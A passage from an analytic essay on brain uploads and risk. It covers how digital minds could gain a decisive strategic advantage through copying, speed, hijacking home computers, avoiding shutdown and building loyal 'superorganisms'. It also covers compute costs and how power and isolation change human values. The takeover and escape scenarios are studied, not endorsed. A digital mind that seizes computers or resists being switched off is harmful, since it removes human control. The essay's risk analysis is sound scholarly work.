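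Soligo and Turner also found that training on different kinds of bad advice pushes a model's internal activity in much the same direction. This helps explain why random changes to the weights have much milder effects. In a network with n weights, a random change overlaps with any one chosen direction by only about 1/√n, or about one part in 84,000 for 7 billion weights. Training moves the weights at every step in a direction that improves performance on the training data, so a small change can have a large effect.

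This is reassuring about independent errors in a scan, but not about errors in a functional model. If the model has one setting for each of 30 kinds of receptor, a random error in those settings overlaps with any given combination of them by about 1/√30, or 18 percent. If some combination of settings weakens concern for others, errors in the model could produce it much more easily than independent errors in a scan could.

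Faulty update rules could act like unintended directed training, because each day of learning could push an upload in the same direction. The upload's employer could also influence it by rewarding it for profit and ignoring how it treated the staff.

### Where the comparison with a brain breaks down

Brains and language models both spread each ability over many connections and use each connection for many abilities, so a bad habit could plausibly spread to other conduct in either. The comparison is weaker for character. A language model has learned from the writing of millions of people, including villains, and can write as any of them. Marta could do an impression of a cruel person, but she has decades of habits and attachments as herself, so her upload probably couldn't adopt another character as easily as a language model can.

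Most of these experiments also measure what a model writes, and a model that praises tyranny in an answer may have no lasting goal of bringing it about. The models' weights normally stay fixed during use, so the experiments can't show what years of learning under slightly wrong rules would do to an upload. Random errors may matter less in brains, which already tolerate a lot of noise, such as synapses that often fail to pass on a signal.

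Damaging a simulated animal would be a closer test. Male flies fight one another, and isolation can make them more aggressive. With a good enough emulation, a researcher could add random errors to a thousand copies and count how many fight more, how many fight less and how many can't stand up. Shiu's model can predict whether a fly will extend its mouthpart in the next second, but it is still far from being able to simulate a fight.

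## How an upload could gain a decisive strategic advantage

The case that an upload could get far enough ahead to dominate the world rests on economic models and on what ordinary software can already do. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the ways a digital mind might outdo a person. It counts allies and resources as advantages, along with intelligence, because all three help an agent get what it wants. A new upload would be no more intelligent than the original person, so its early advantages would come from being software.

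### Speed and copying

A mind on a faster computer has more time to think. Sotala calculates that a speed advantage of only 10 percent gives a mind more than an extra month every year. An upload running at five times human speed could put forty hours of work into its reply to a rival's offer in an eight-hour day. If uploads designed better chips and then ran on them, they could design the next generation even sooner. Sotala expects this loop to stop at some bottleneck, such as the time it takes to build the chips. Faster thinking also wouldn't shorten a vaccine trial or make crops grow faster.

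Copying an upload saves the money and time that training takes. Sotala cites an American estimate that raising a child to 18 costs between $216,000 and $252,000, and most people need two or three decades before they can do productive work. If one upload spent four years learning tax law, a thousand copies could know it the same afternoon, provided there were enough computers to run them.

Extra copies help only with work that they can share out. Sotala quotes Amdahl's law, a formula for computer processors that applies equally well to workers. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n workers, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of:

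1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90 percent of a job can be divided among copies of an upload, 100 copies finish it about nine times as fast as one, and a million copies finish it slightly less than ten times as fast. Copies are more useful for work that consists of many separate tasks, such as auditing a million companies or listening to a million telephone calls.

An upload might also steal the computers it needs. Sotala estimated that a digital mind as good at hacking as the best malware writers could take over enough home computers to run 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed that future computers would be a hundred times as powerful and that the mind would need only 10¹³ operations a second. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 assessment, puts an upload's needs at 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second or more, over twice what Sotala's stolen network could supply. An upload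 would probably have to rent or break into data centres instead.

### Trust and saved states

Large groups of people cooperate badly because each member hopes the others will do the work. Copies of one person might do better. In *Emulations Go Foom*, a 2008 online debate, the researcher Carl Shulman told Hanson that a company could upload a few experts with the same ideology and soon have millions of workers with the same aims. These workers could buy computers in several countries, lobby governments and make deals as a bloc.

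Hanson disagreed, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. The conflict between Marta and her copy over $40,000 supports Hanson's objection. Two copies on two servers would have the same conflict whenever there was enough money to run only one of them. They would cooperate perfectly only if each cared little about its own survival.

Shulman (2010) thinks some people already have attitudes that would lead their copies to accept deletion and care about one another. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives. Someone who holds this view might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking.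 A soldier who would die for her country might do so repeatedly if other copies could carry on her life. Even a woman who cared only about her own future selves would want her copies to be fond of one another, because she would care about all of them.

An employer could make far better use of saved states if an upload were willing to be deleted. The employer could save the upload regularly, find the moment when it worked best, start a fresh copy from that moment for every short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman suggests that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, because no copy would be tired, bored or asleep.

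A government could also use saved states to keep its uploads loyal. It could put copies through staged temptations, pick a saved state whose copies passed, and start every soldier, clerk and police officer from it. If it replaced them all with fresh copies from the same state after a short period of work, their values would have little time to drift. Shulman points out that each of the other residents could have one such copy watching them, and that this surveillance might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

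### Self-modification

An upload could also try to change how it thinks. Sotala expects this to be harder for an upload than for an AI designed to be easy to modify. Salamon and Shulman compare the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part disrupts others. But an upload wouldn't need to understand its brain to experiment on it. It could simulate the effects of a drug or an operation on thousands of copies of itself, test them all and keep the best.

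The obvious targets for improvement are boredom, fatigue and common errors of reasoning. Any change that made an upload better at finding improvements would help it find more. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* predicts that a true upload could raise its own intelligence and then "somehow" stop AI from killing everyone, which leaves most of the difficulty unexplained.

Self-modification can also backfire. Sotala imagines an upload that can't bear the thought of its friends dying, so it gives itself the delusion that they will always be alive. After that it may see no reason to remove the delusion.

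### Power without malice

Suppose a malaria researcher named Tomas becomes an upload and makes 50 copies of himself to look for a vaccine. The copies need computers, so half of them take paid work and invest the earnings. When a competitor asks a court to shut them down, they hire lawyers and move some copies abroad. They befriend several ministers, who find them useful. After ten years they own a great many data centres, and no government could easily stop them.

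An upload that wanted to be a dictator could have done the same. Money, computers, allies and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any large aim, so the way an upload gains power doesn't show how it will use it.

Fear can motivate a group to seek a decisive advantage as strongly as ambition can. In the 2008 debate, Hanson said he could imagine how an economically powerful Stalin might run an upload project, and hoped nobody would run one that way. Shulman answered that a group of social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might do so too. They would expect uncontrolled copying to start wars and push wages below what a human needs to live on, and they would know that publishing their methods would give a future Stalin the chance to run such a project.

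### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman argues that even if nobody set out to build a bloc of loyal copies, competition would favour one. He calls such a bloc a superorganism, meaning a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. His argument has four steps:

1. Employers copy skilled uploads for as long as a copy earns more than its computer costs to rent.
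2. Copying drives wages down, and demand drives rents up, until an upload earns just enough to pay for its own computer.
3. At that point, a group with a small advantage in productivity can outbid the others for computers. Groups that freely delete and restart their members have such an advantage.
4. Uploads that insist on their own survival can no longer pay their rent, so self-sacrificing groups come to make up most of the population.

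Given time, even a small growth advantage would let superorganisms outnumber other uploads. Suppose superorganisms begin as 1 percent of all uploads, and the ratio of their number to that of other uploads grows by 5 percent each month. After t months the ratio is 1.05ᵗ/99, so they reach half the population in about eight years and 99 percent in about sixteen. With a 20 percent advantage they reach half in just over two years. These figures are invented, and they assume that the other uploads never find a way to catch up.

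A country could forbid superorganisms, but Shulman doubts that a ban would last. He cites Hanson's suggestion that an upload economy might double in size within weeks, in which case a country that allowed superorganisms could quickly become much stronger than one that banned them.

Superorganisms would also be more dangerous in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Attacking would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion and replace its members with copies run on captured computers. This assumes that saved copies and the means of running them survive the retaliation, which a sensible enemy would try to prevent.

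The same abilities could help keep the peace. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could send joint teams of inspectors into both territories and limit them to short, public messages. Restoring the inspectors to an earlier state afterwards would erase their memory of any military secrets they had seen. Shulman thinks many groups might combine this way into what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to settle the world's most important disputes. He thinks a singleton would be dangerous if its values were bad, but might also offer an escape from endless competition.

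### Hanson's reply

Hanson expects competition to prevent any one group from dominating. Different teams might be the first to make an upload, to sell one, and to make one cheaply. Success would depend on thousands of small improvements, as well as on suppliers, marketing and regulators, and news of what worked would leak. He allows that a leading nation might dominate the world, but no more than Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

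In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he replies to the later paper, mainly objecting that shared values are hard to maintain in a large group. Teams are usually more loyal than companies, and companies more loyal than nations. Parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change as they adapt. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly, for instance because they don't know what the others are doing.

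Hanson also thinks that constantly restarting one version of an upload would slow innovation. Suppose one copy of Marta spends five years on shipping contracts and another spends five on hospital accounts. There may be no way to merge what they have learned. If a superorganism keeps only one all-purpose Marta, she will be worse at each job than the copy that specialized in it.

Hanson adds that property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits of self-sacrifice. An upload could agree before it was copied that each copy would start with a fixed sum and stop running when it could no longer pay its rent. Farmers have long faced a similar threat, starvation, without belonging to a superorganism. Hanson grants that when copies of one highly trained upload fill an entire occupation, they will find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but he sees no reason for this to extend to a whole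 civilisation.

Hanson is more convincing about a market with many competing companies. If Shulman's groups are only slightly more productive, contracts may well make up the difference, and selection would then not favour the groups. But contracts depend on a government strong enough to enforce them, and Shulman's more worrying case is a government that runs the project itself. There, a state with much of the world's computing hardware uploads only people it trusts, puts copies of them in charge of its weapons, and never has to sell anything.

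Hanson and Shulman also disagree about whether self-interest would restrain a leader. Hanson says it has always discouraged the rich and powerful from "capricious devastation". Shulman replies that rulers spare people partly because people can be taxed or traded with, and that this reason disappears once a person's work is worth less than the food they eat. He expects most leaders to begin by disarming others rather than killing them, but a disarmed population would have to rely on the leader's conscience.

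### How selection could remove empathy or caution

An exact upload of a kind person could have unkind successors even if nobody wanted that. Suppose a project makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of Marta's upload, counts how many invoices each one processes, and keeps the ten that process the most. Suppose also that copies that care more about other people tend to work slightly slower, perhaps because they worry about customers in debt and spend longer on each file, and that the correlation between productivity and concern is −0.2.

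The best ten will be about 2.7 standard deviations above average in productivity. Their concern will therefore average about 0.2 × 2.7, or 0.5, standard deviations below where it started. If the project repeats this with the same spread of alterations each time, concern will fall by about 3.2 standard deviations over six rounds. The drop in any single round may not look alarming, and the engineers may never have measured concern.

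In other jobs, copies that care about people could perform better. A nurse or a negotiator who doesn't care how people feel may do the work badly, so a project that selected for results would keep the caring copies. But the project might only be selecting for skill at reading people, which con artists also have.

Caution could disappear more easily, because cautious people and uploads are less likely to take part. If scanning kills the original, the first volunteers will be people willing to take that risk. Most experimental copies will probably be damaged, so uploads horrified by this will refuse to experiment on themselves, and only those untroubled by it will continue. Shulman warns that competition could also force everyone to adopt a change that raises output but risks insanity or altered values.

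All this requires some of the changes to be improvements, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would be. Hanson expects people to find the easy gains early and progress slowly after that. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he argues that evolution has already shaped human minds for loyal teamwork, so making them better at it would probably make them worse in some other way, such as by reducing mental agility. Shulman himself expects most alterations to leave an upload impaired or mentally ill.

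In the invoice example, suppose the average alteration lowered productivity by four standard deviations. Even the best of 1,000 altered copies would then usually be less productive than the original, so the project would keep using the original and concern wouldn't fall. With a million altered copies, the project could expect about 30 to be more productive than the original. How far selection could change an upload therefore depends partly on how many copies a project can make.

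A superorganism has some protection against this kind of drift. It can keep the unaltered version, have that version examine each proposed change, and delete any successor it dislikes. The tight control that would help a group of copies take over the world would also help the group keep its original values, whatever they were.

### What 100 copies would cost

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one upload would need as much computing hardware as 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The upload could run at up to about five times human speed.

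The price is per hour of real time. The number of chips depends on the memory needed to hold the state of 170 trillion synapses, and the same chips can run the upload at any speed up to their limit. An upload running at five times human speed therefore costs the same per hour of real time as one running at human speed, and each hour of thinking it experiences costs a fifth as much.

An upload couldn't quite run at the highest speed for the lowest price, though. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so at five times human speed each step must finish within 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11 microseconds. With 10,000 chips they would take about 22, which is already too long.

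| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for one upload | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Price per hour for one upload | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Chips for 100 copies | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Yearly cost of 100 copies | $17.5 billion | $35 billion | $70 billion |

At normal speed, 100 copies working human hours would complete 100 working years in a calendar year. At five times that speed, they would complete 500. If their employer also kept restarting them in a rested state so that they never stopped, each copy would work 43,800 subjective hours a year. With 2,000 hours in a working year, the group would complete about 2,200 working years.

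On the central estimate, an upload's working year would then cost between $16 million and $70 million, compared with $400,000 for a senior professional at $200 an hour. Two million chips is about 5 percent of the 40 million that the assessment expects to exist worldwide by the end of 2026. Even if all 40 million ran uploads, there could be only 2,000 uploads. Testing a million altered copies of Marta at once would cost the project at least $20 billion an hour.

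Older scenarios assumed far higher speeds. Salamon and Shulman imagine a country that is four years ahead of its rivals and runs its uploads a thousand times faster than people, which gives the uploads 4,000 subjective years to prepare. At five times human speed, they would have 20 years. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that one upload could become "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers". Based on the 2026 figures, the first uploads would be few and not especially fast.

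Better chips alone might not make thousandfold speeds possible. A brain running that fast would have a tenth of a microsecond for each step, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. Thousands of chips spread across a large building couldn't exchange signals quickly enough, so the whole brain would have to fit into a much smaller machine. The largest simulation so far, in 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, about 120 times slower than real time.

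These estimates are rough. The assessment's author says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly wrote the appendices with the detailed calculations. An upload might need much more detail than the estimates assume. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely requirement was between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second, and the new estimate is at or below the bottom of that range. The requirement could also be much lower. Engineers might train a smaller network to imitate the upload, and one estimate of the computation behind human thought is about a thousand times lower than the computation needed to simulate the biology. But it would be hard to show that the imitation kept the original's values over months or years.

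Computers will also keep improving, so the date of the first upload matters. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that uploads would probably be safer if they came sooner, because slower processors would make their effects more gradual. If the first upload arrives after decades of cheaper chips, it could be copied thousands of times almost at once.

### Competing with AI

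Hanson said in 2008 that his scenario assumed uploads "without other forms of machine intelligence", which no longer looks realistic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that experts expect human uploads in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and that most of their forecasts are only for simulating a brain for a few seconds. The paper predicts AI as capable as people within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

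The dates for AI and for human emulation are both uncertain. The assessment quotes Schons, who puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. AI could therefore arrive much later than expected and still come before the first emulation.

An upload would then have to compete with software that does the same work for far less money. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 20,000 chips needed for one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Such a model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an upload would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. AI systems can also be copied, restarted and set to work together, so none of these abilities would give an upload an advantage over them.

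An upload might try to steal computing power instead of paying for it. Eckersley and Sandberg think uploads are comparatively safe if computer owners can defend their machines, but could upset the balance between states if computing power is easy to steal. If data centres are easy to break into, though, AI systems and the people who direct them will probably exploit the weakness long before an upload can.

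An upload could still become powerful by owning or directing AI systems. It might inherit its original's fortune, or hold an office that voters wouldn't give to a machine. But a living billionaire or president could use AI in the same way, so most of the upload's power would come from the AI rather than from being an upload. The upload would have some advantages over a living ruler, since it wouldn't age and could put a copy of itself in charge of every ministry.

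An upload could therefore plausibly gain a decisive strategic advantage if uploads arrive before strong AI and are cheap to run. This is much less plausible if strong AI already exists. Uploads might become important again if governments banned further AI development but allowed uploads, or if an upload stayed in power long enough for computers to become thousands of times cheaper.

### From uploads to AI

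If uploads came first, they probably wouldn't remain the most capable minds for long. Salamon and Shulman point out that if human researchers can design an advanced AI, uploaded researchers can design one faster. This shift from uploads to AI would be Bostrom's second transition. He thinks uploads could make it safer, partly because they would already be fast and numerous. According to *Superintelligence 27*, uploads might also find an AI easier to control than people would, since the gap in ability would be smaller.

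Bostrom adds that uploads could extend the leading group's advantage, which might let it develop AI without much interference from rivals. This would help a careful group take its time, but it would also leave fewer competitors who could stop a reckless one.

Salamon and Shulman hope that uploads would use their time well. In an arms race, each side has a reason to skip safety work, and a longer lead weakens that reason. Uploads might also take a longer view than people do, because they could expect to live for centuries and would already have seen technology transform their lives. And if uploads sped up whenever computers did, the AI programs they were testing would not seem to them to get any faster, which would make the programs easier to monitor.

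At five times human speed, much of this hope remains, but it is weaker. A group one year ahead of its rivals would get five years of thought from that lead, which is useful but may not be enough for a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. The group would also have to resist using those five years to make its AI more powerful.

AI now looks likely to come before uploads and to help make the first ones. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that this would take at least six months after AI becomes as capable as people, and quite possibly more than a year. Someone would have to grow neurons to work out their update rules, test the method on mice, and then scan a human brain. AI would keep improving during that time unless governments stopped it. The paper gives about a 1 percent chance that uploads both turn out to be useful for safety and the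 world agrees to such a pause.

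## What power and isolation do to people with unaltered brains

An exact upload has an undamaged brain, so evidence about injuries and drugs doesn't help predict its behaviour. But its situation would be new. An upload of Marta might control thousands of people's pay, think several times faster than anyone outside its server, and run for centuries. If such a life would have made Marta cruel, it would make her upload cruel too. The closest evidence comes from healthy people in unusual circumstances.

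### Power over other people's pay

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested what power does to people by appointing leaders at random. Comparing managers with clerks can't isolate the effect of power, because selfish people may be more likely to seek promotion. The researchers recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and made 162 of them leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers in the same room.

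By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, and the points were worth real money. The leader could give up 10 points so that everyone got 210, or take 50 extra points at a total cost of 60 to the followers. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points at a total cost of 180 to the followers. Each leader chose once.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, later used the same pay-offs with students at another European university, and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. These are the percentages of leaders who took extra points:

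| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

The fourth option made selfish choices more common in both experiments, but extra followers had a clear effect only in the first. That effect is ambiguous. A single follower lost all 60 points, while three followers lost 20 each, so leaders with more followers may have been more selfish because they did less harm to each person. The fourth option also paid three times as much as the other selfish one, which could tempt someone whose values hadn't changed.

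The later result also depends on excluding 14 leaders from very small sessions. When Giurge and colleagues included them, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can tell who their followers are.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent chose the selfish option. The researchers announced this result, appointed 168 leaders and had each of them make 15 decisions. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got the more lucrative selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 81 percent of those with more power broke the rule they had endorsed by choosing selfishly at least once in the last ten rounds, as did 53 percent of those who still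 had a single follower.

The researchers describe a leader's choice with a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the value to a leader of taking an amount x is:

U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

Bendahan and colleagues model a leader who starts with pay L and gains l from each unit taken. Social norms allow the leader to take up to n units, and each unit beyond that causes the leader discomfort c(p), where p is the leader's power. The leader breaks the norm whenever l is greater than c(p). The researchers assume that c(p) falls as power grows.

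An exact upload would inherit its original's whole function c(p). But nobody has measured that function with more than three followers or more than a few dozen dollars at stake, and Marta herself couldn't say how much discomfort she would feel about cheating a million people.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) argues that power lets people act on the character they already have. It combines a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfishness among people with a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral wasn't central to how they saw themselves, and with less selfishness among people with a strong one.

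This would be good news for a project that could choose whom to upload. In the Swiss results, though, leaders who scored high on a test of honesty started out less selfish, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of gaining power. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and neither involved anything like the power of a government.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 comparisons from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found no significant overall effect of temporary power on helpful or generous behaviour. The effect depended on whether other people could see the behaviour. Powerful people were 0.75 standard deviations more generous than powerless ones in public and 0.37 less generous in private, although the private result is just compatible with no effect.

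These two averages come from only 10 and 13 comparisons. Some results that Zhu and colleagues list also have a minus sign that contradicts the range printed beside them, so the exact sizes are doubtful. If the pattern is real, an upload might behave well while people could watch it, and worse once it controlled the cameras they used to do so.

Most of the pooled comparisons relied on methods such as asking people to remember a time when they had power, which may not work well. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies of this general kind, which overall found no evidence that feeling powerful changes how much people care about their reputation. Lammers et al. suggest that the recall method works only when the memory comes easily. That may explain some of the failures but also makes the theory harder to refute. The 29 comparisons that put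 people in a more or less powerful position also averaged close to zero.

### Rulers with fewer constraints

Rulers have far more power than students in a laboratory, and researchers can compare how they behave under tighter and looser constraints. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used audits of Brazilian towns that the federal government had picked by lottery. They found that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27 percent less public money than mayors who couldn't.

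The political scientist Barbara Harff studied 126 state failures, such as civil wars and collapses of government, that began between 1955 and 1997. Thirty-five of them led to the mass killing of an ethnic or political group. Failures under autocratic governments were about three and a half times as likely to lead to mass killing as failures under democratic ones. Weak constraints on rulers may not explain the whole difference, because autocracies differ from democracies in other ways.

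Some people behave well even when nobody can punish them. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from countries with little corruption left few fines unpaid, while those from more corrupt countries often left many. When the city gained the power to confiscate diplomatic number plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98 percent. Character and enforcement evidently both mattered, though parking illegally is much less tempting than abusing power over a country.

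A ruler's personal qualities seem to matter most when constraints on the ruler are weakest. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of those deaths was close to random. Economic growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. If an upload had a decisive strategic advantage, the choice of whom to upload could therefore matter more than the choice of any president.

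Dearnaley's argument from Stalin draws on a very unusual group. Most autocrats wanted power, fought for it and defeated rivals who may have had more scruples. They also had to stay in power. Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two thirds of them. Dictators who hesitate to jail plotters may lose power too soon to be included in many studies.

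Data on autocrats probably overstate the danger from someone like Marta, who has never wanted to run anything larger than an accounts department, but nobody knows by how much. Her upload might have less reason than a dictator to fear plotters, and so less reason to be brutal, but it would also need other people's cooperation less.

Hereditary monarchs are a somewhat better sample, because they didn't have to seek the job. Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century and found that states did worse under less able rulers, mainly where no parliament restrained them. But they measured ability, and an able monarch can also be cruel.

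### Solitary cells and polar winters

An upload that ran faster than everyone else would be partly alone, even if people talked to it all day. Solitary confinement in prison is an extreme comparison. Henrik Steen Andersen and his collaborators followed Danish prisoners awaiting trial and found that psychiatric disorders developed in 28 percent of those in solitary confinement and 15 percent of those who lived among other prisoners. Most were adjustment disorders, such as anxiety or low mood in response to stress.

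Fatos Kaba and colleagues examined almost 245,000 stays in New York City's jails. About 7 percent of the stays included solitary confinement, but the prisoners involved committed 53 percent of the acts of self-harm. Solitary may not have caused all the extra harm, because disturbed prisoners are more likely to end up there and some hurt themselves to get out.

A year-long study in Colorado found much less damage. Maureen O'Keefe and her collaborators tested men in solitary, in ordinary prisons and in a psychiatric prison every few months. Those in solitary generally didn't deteriorate more than the other groups. Critics objected that some men in the comparison groups had also spent time in solitary, and that the study relied heavily on prisoners' self-reports.

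People who choose isolation cope better. Lawrence Palinkas and his collaborators interviewed 313 people at the end of a winter in Antarctica and found that about 5 percent had a psychiatric disorder. The interviewees had passed medical and psychological screening, had work to do and knew when they would leave. An upload might also have passed screening and have work to do, but not know when its isolation would end.

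In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner's group found that one man reported symptoms of depression in 93 percent of the weeks, while two showed no distress or disturbed behaviour. Two of the men accounted for 85 percent of the conflicts the crew reported. Six people is a tiny sample, but the range of reactions suggests a project couldn't predict one upload's reaction from another's.

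Isolation may also change the brain itself. Alexander Stahn and his collaborators scanned nine people before and after 14 months at a German station in Antarctica and found that part of the hippocampus had shrunk by about 7 percent. The cause might have been monotony, lack of company or something else about the station. An exact upload's update rules would reproduce any such change caused by its experiences.

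Most of this research measured distress, sleep and self-harm. Hardly any of it tested whether isolated people came to care less about others, so the idea that isolation leads to harmful values is mostly a guess.

### Thinking faster than everyone else

How lonely a fast upload would be depends on its speed. These are the waits it would experience at the five times human speed that current hardware estimates allow, and at Hanson's thousand times:

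| Event in the outside world | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-second sentence | 50 seconds | Nearly 3 hours |
| A colleague's eight-hour sleep | 40 hours | 11 months |
| Friday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m. | 13 days | More than 7 years |

An upload running at five times human speed could live much as people at remote stations do. It could write letters, listen to recordings and read while it waited for replies. Conversation with people at normal speed would be tedious, but the upload could slow down to talk to family.

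If an upload ran at a thousand times human speed, nobody outside could provide ordinary company. The upload might come to see people as like trees, which change so slowly that it is easy to forget they are alive. Prison studies are not a good guide to this, because even a prisoner in solitary sees a guard who moves and speaks at normal speed. In other ways, the upload would be less isolated than that prisoner, because it would have books, work and a virtual world.

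Several uploads running at the same speed could talk, joke and argue normally, and notice if one of them was becoming strange. But each would need its own computers, and a small, closed group of fast uploads might get on well together while losing patience with everyone outside it. The Mars-500 crew reported conflicts with mission control about five times as often as conflicts with one another.

Copies of one person would be worse company for each other than different people would. Fifty copies of Marta would start with the same memories, tell the same stories and miss the same mistakes. If running at high speed gradually made one copy contemptuous of ordinary people, it would probably do the same to the rest, leaving none of them in a good position to object.

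### How much people change in a lifetime

Psychologists often measure the stability of personality by testing the same people years apart and checking whether they keep the same rank. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means that everyone kept their place, from the most generous person to the least, and a correlation of 0 means that the first ranking doesn't help predict the second.

In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies of personality, adjusting the results to a gap of nearly seven years between tests. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores rose from 0.31 in early childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. Values also seem fairly stable. Taciano Milfont's group followed almost 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people largely kept their rank within the group on values such as tradition, security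 and concern for others.

People change more over longer periods. Rodica Damian's group compared the personalities of about 1,800 Americans at 16 and 66 and found an average correlation of about 0.31 between the two ages. A Scottish study by Mathew Harris's group covered 63 years and found no significant stability in any of the six traits it measured. However, the ratings at 14 came from teachers, and those at 77 came from the participants and people who knew them, so the change of raters may explain some of the apparent change.

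These figures allow very different predictions about centuries. Suppose the correlation starts at 0.74 over seven years and shrinks by the same proportion every seven years after that:

r(t) = 0.74^(t/7)

It would be 0.12 after 50 years and almost zero after 200. The American result is higher than 0.12, so perhaps part of a personality is permanent. A formula with a permanent part fits better:

r(t) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.63^(t/7)

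This also gives 0.74 after seven years, but 0.33 after 50 years and 0.30 after 200. Nobody has lived for 200 years, so no study can show which formula would hold. An upload running at five times human speed would experience 200 years in 40 calendar years.

Rankings also don't show changes that affect everyone. If a thousand uploads all became half as kind, their order would stay the same, and the correlation between their kindness before and after would be 1. People tend to become more conscientious and emotionally stable during adulthood, which is mildly encouraging. But jobs, marriages, children and neighbours probably help to produce that change and then keep people's personalities stable, and an upload might lose all of them in its first year.

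Human learning has also never had to work for longer than a lifetime. After 300 years of experience, a person's learning rules might produce wisdom, rigid habits, or a mind that had overwritten most of its original values. Even a perfect copy of those rules would carry this risk.

### Choosing whom to upload

Early volunteers will probably be unusually willing to take risks, especially if scanning kills the original. People who are already dying have less to lose, so their attitude to risk may be more typical. A project could also scan the preserved brains of people who have died, but people who pay to have their brains preserved aren't a random sample either.

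*Uploading Brain into Computer* proposes a careful worldwide search for candidates rather than waiting for volunteers. Candidates would be between 21 and 65, with no serious brain injury, violent conviction, or diagnosis such as antisocial personality disorder. The ideal candidate would be compassionate, dislike conflict, and care more about justice and other people's welfare than about power. Staff and their relatives couldn't apply because they might feel pressured to volunteer.

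Applicants would first complete a long, tedious set of tests meant to put off anyone who wasn't serious. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as possible, so that finalists had time to withdraw and the researchers could see how they behaved.

The plan would exclude many obviously bad candidates, but a patient and ambitious person would get through the tedious tests easily. The finalists would also know that the researchers were watching, and public behaviour may be a poor guide to what powerful people do in private. A project could add a test like the Swiss experiment, with real money and no visible observer, but it would still have to predict how candidates would use great power from how they used a little.

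A lottery might help to keep out people who want the role too much. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues compared ways of appointing group leaders in a laboratory. Leaders chosen by competitive selection combined with a random draw showed less hubris. According to *Randomly selecting leaders could prove to be a remedy for hubris* (2020), overconfident leaders were also less likely to misuse their position if they owed it partly to chance. A project could screen a thousand volunteers, keep the best fifty and draw lots. The winner would know that 49 others were about as suitable, but might forget this after a century in charge.

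*Uploading Brain into Computer* favors uploading a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, so that they could restrain any member who went wrong. Whether this is safer than uploading one person depends on how power is divided. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five uploads has an independent 20 percent chance of coming to abuse great power. If any one of them could seize control alone, the chance of disaster would be 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single upload. If seizing control required three of the five, the chance would be about 6 percent.

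The chances wouldn't be independent, because all five would share the same isolation, speed and temptations. Choosing people from different countries and professions would reduce the correlation, and so would giving some of the votes to people outside the server, as long as the uploads were willing to wait for them.
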